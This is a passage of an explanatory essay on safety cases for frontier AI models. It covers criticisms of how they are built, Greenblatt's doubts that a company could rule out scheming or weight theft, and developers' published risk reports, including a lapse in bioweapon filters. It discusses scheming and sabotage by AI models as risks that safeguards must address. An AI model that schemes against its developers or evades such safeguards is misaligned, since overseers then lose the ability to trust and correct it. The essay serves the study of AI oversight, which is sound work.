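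Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases for resting on false premises, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible criticism. One remedy is to write down the defeaters before testing. In the worked case, the developer could have stated in advance that any method that pushed the score above 50% would defeat premise 4, which would have made the researcher's result harder to dismiss as unrealistic.

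### What AI safety cases leave out

Habli and colleagues rejected the criticism that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. In established industries, engineers are supposed to start the safety case at the beginning and keep it up to date until the system goes out of use. Feakins and colleagues, who include Habli, find that work on AI safety cases mostly ignores this practice and concentrates on tests shortly before deployment, so developers call a model safe because they found nothing wrong with it.

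They compare this with aircraft engines. Engineers test an engine by throwing birds into it, but their confidence that an aircraft is safe also rests on a long series of design decisions that made a crash less likely. For an AI model, the equivalent might be removing some weapons-related text from the training data, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and then monitoring how people use it.

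Feakins and colleagues also think AI developers skip much of the work of identifying hazards. In other industries, engineers list everything that could cause harm, decide how much risk is acceptable and record what they did about each hazard. Work on AI safety cases tends to start with a few catastrophes, such as events that kill thousands of people or cause billions of dollars in damage. That leaves unclear what to do about a fault, such as a model pursuing the wrong goal, that usually causes minor harm but might occasionally cause a catastrophe.

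They found a more basic mistake in a published template for cyberattacks. The template put test evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of attack, without an argument for why that evidence was enough. The worked case would have the same fault if the developer went straight from the 30% score to the conclusion and left out premises 1, 2, 4 and 5.

Most of this criticism seems right, though the comparison with engines has limits. An engineer knows why a thicker fan blade survives a bird strike, but nobody can predict with similar confidence which abilities a model will have after its training data changes. Evidence from development can strengthen an AI safety case, but not as much as it strengthens the case for an engine. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for structured safety documentation before training continues would at least make developers start documenting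 safety earlier.

### Could companies make a strong case in time?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a more pessimistic objection, which concerns what he calls high-assurance safety cases. To make one, a company might have to show that its total risk of causing an existential catastrophe is below about 0.25%. If, within four years, companies build AI that is better than top human experts at nearly all intellectual work, Greenblatt puts the chance that they could make such a case at less than 20%.

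One reason is security, because a thief who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards. The company would have to protect the weights against the best hackers of the most powerful states, and Greenblatt doubts that any company could do this within four years without crippling its own work.

The other main reason is scheming. Greenblatt might still put the chance of scheming at around 3% even if almost all the evidence about a model were favourable, which he considers unlikely. The company would then need further evidence strong enough to cut the risk about 12-fold, to 0.25%. He thinks safeguards might not provide that, especially if staff built them in a hurry.

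Greenblatt doesn't expect companies to stop when they can't make a safety case, because a pause of several years would end their ability to compete. He also thinks a company that is notably more responsible than its rivals often shouldn't stop, because it could use its models to reduce the danger from less careful developers, for example through safety research. This argument is much weaker if governments or an agreement could make every developer pause. Greenblatt treats that possibility separately and considers it unlikely soon.

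Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its commitment to pause, and the same conflict of interest applies. But safety cases can be useful even if Greenblatt's forecast is right. If a company releases a model that it can't show to be safe, a public list would still let regulators and customers see which unsupported premises it is relying on.

Greenblatt also worries that writing a safety case harms researchers' thinking by encouraging them to argue that a model is safe. He would rather they collected evidence about how large the risk is, including evidence of danger that could persuade people to act. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case should already involve gathering such evidence throughout development. They think his objection accurately describes "paper safety", in which people write a safety case to approve a decision already made.

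### What developers have published

No developer appears to have published a complete safety case for a frontier model. AISI's researchers say that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct one. In 2025, Google DeepMind published something close to one part of a safety case, arguing from tests that its models lacked the abilities they would need to scheme successfully. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to build on that argument for an imaginary company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They concluded that customers would benefit from ready-made safety cases for the underlying models, but that developers don't currently supply them.

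Anthropic's risk reports are the nearest thing to safety cases in regular use. Anthropic (2025) described its pilot report on sabotage as "not currently load-bearing" under its policy, because Claude Opus 4 hadn't crossed the threshold that would have required one. The pilot report was mainly practice for later models. Anthropic now plans to publish a broader risk report every three to six months. These reports contain claims, arguments and evidence, but they cover the company's overall risk at intervals, so a new model can come out between reports.

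The August 2026 report contains a real defeater. Anthropic relies partly on filters to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons, and that part of its argument assumes the filters are on. The company discovered that they had been off for eleven months for some contractors, who exchanged 133 million messages with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap removed part of the support for Anthropic's February assessment, though it doesn't show that any contractor got help with a weapon. The company retroactively downgraded that assessment, but its new estimate of the risk was still no higher than "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

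Anthropic didn't have to reveal the gap, and the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company for publishing mistakes of this kind. But a safety case is fragile when only the company that wrote it can correct it, and outsiders had no way to check whether the filters were on.

The August report is also 186 pages long. Haddon-Cave complained that consultants padded safety cases to give them a "thud factor", and AI can now produce convincing pages much faster than consultants could. Barrett and colleagues worry that executives under time pressure will approve documents that nobody fully understands. They propose that the decision-maker sign a statement that they understand the case well enough, and list what they don't understand. Other people could then test whether the signer can explain the argument, predict what would happen if a premise failed, and change their mind if one does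 fail. Barrett and colleagues have designed such tests but haven't yet tried them on anyone.
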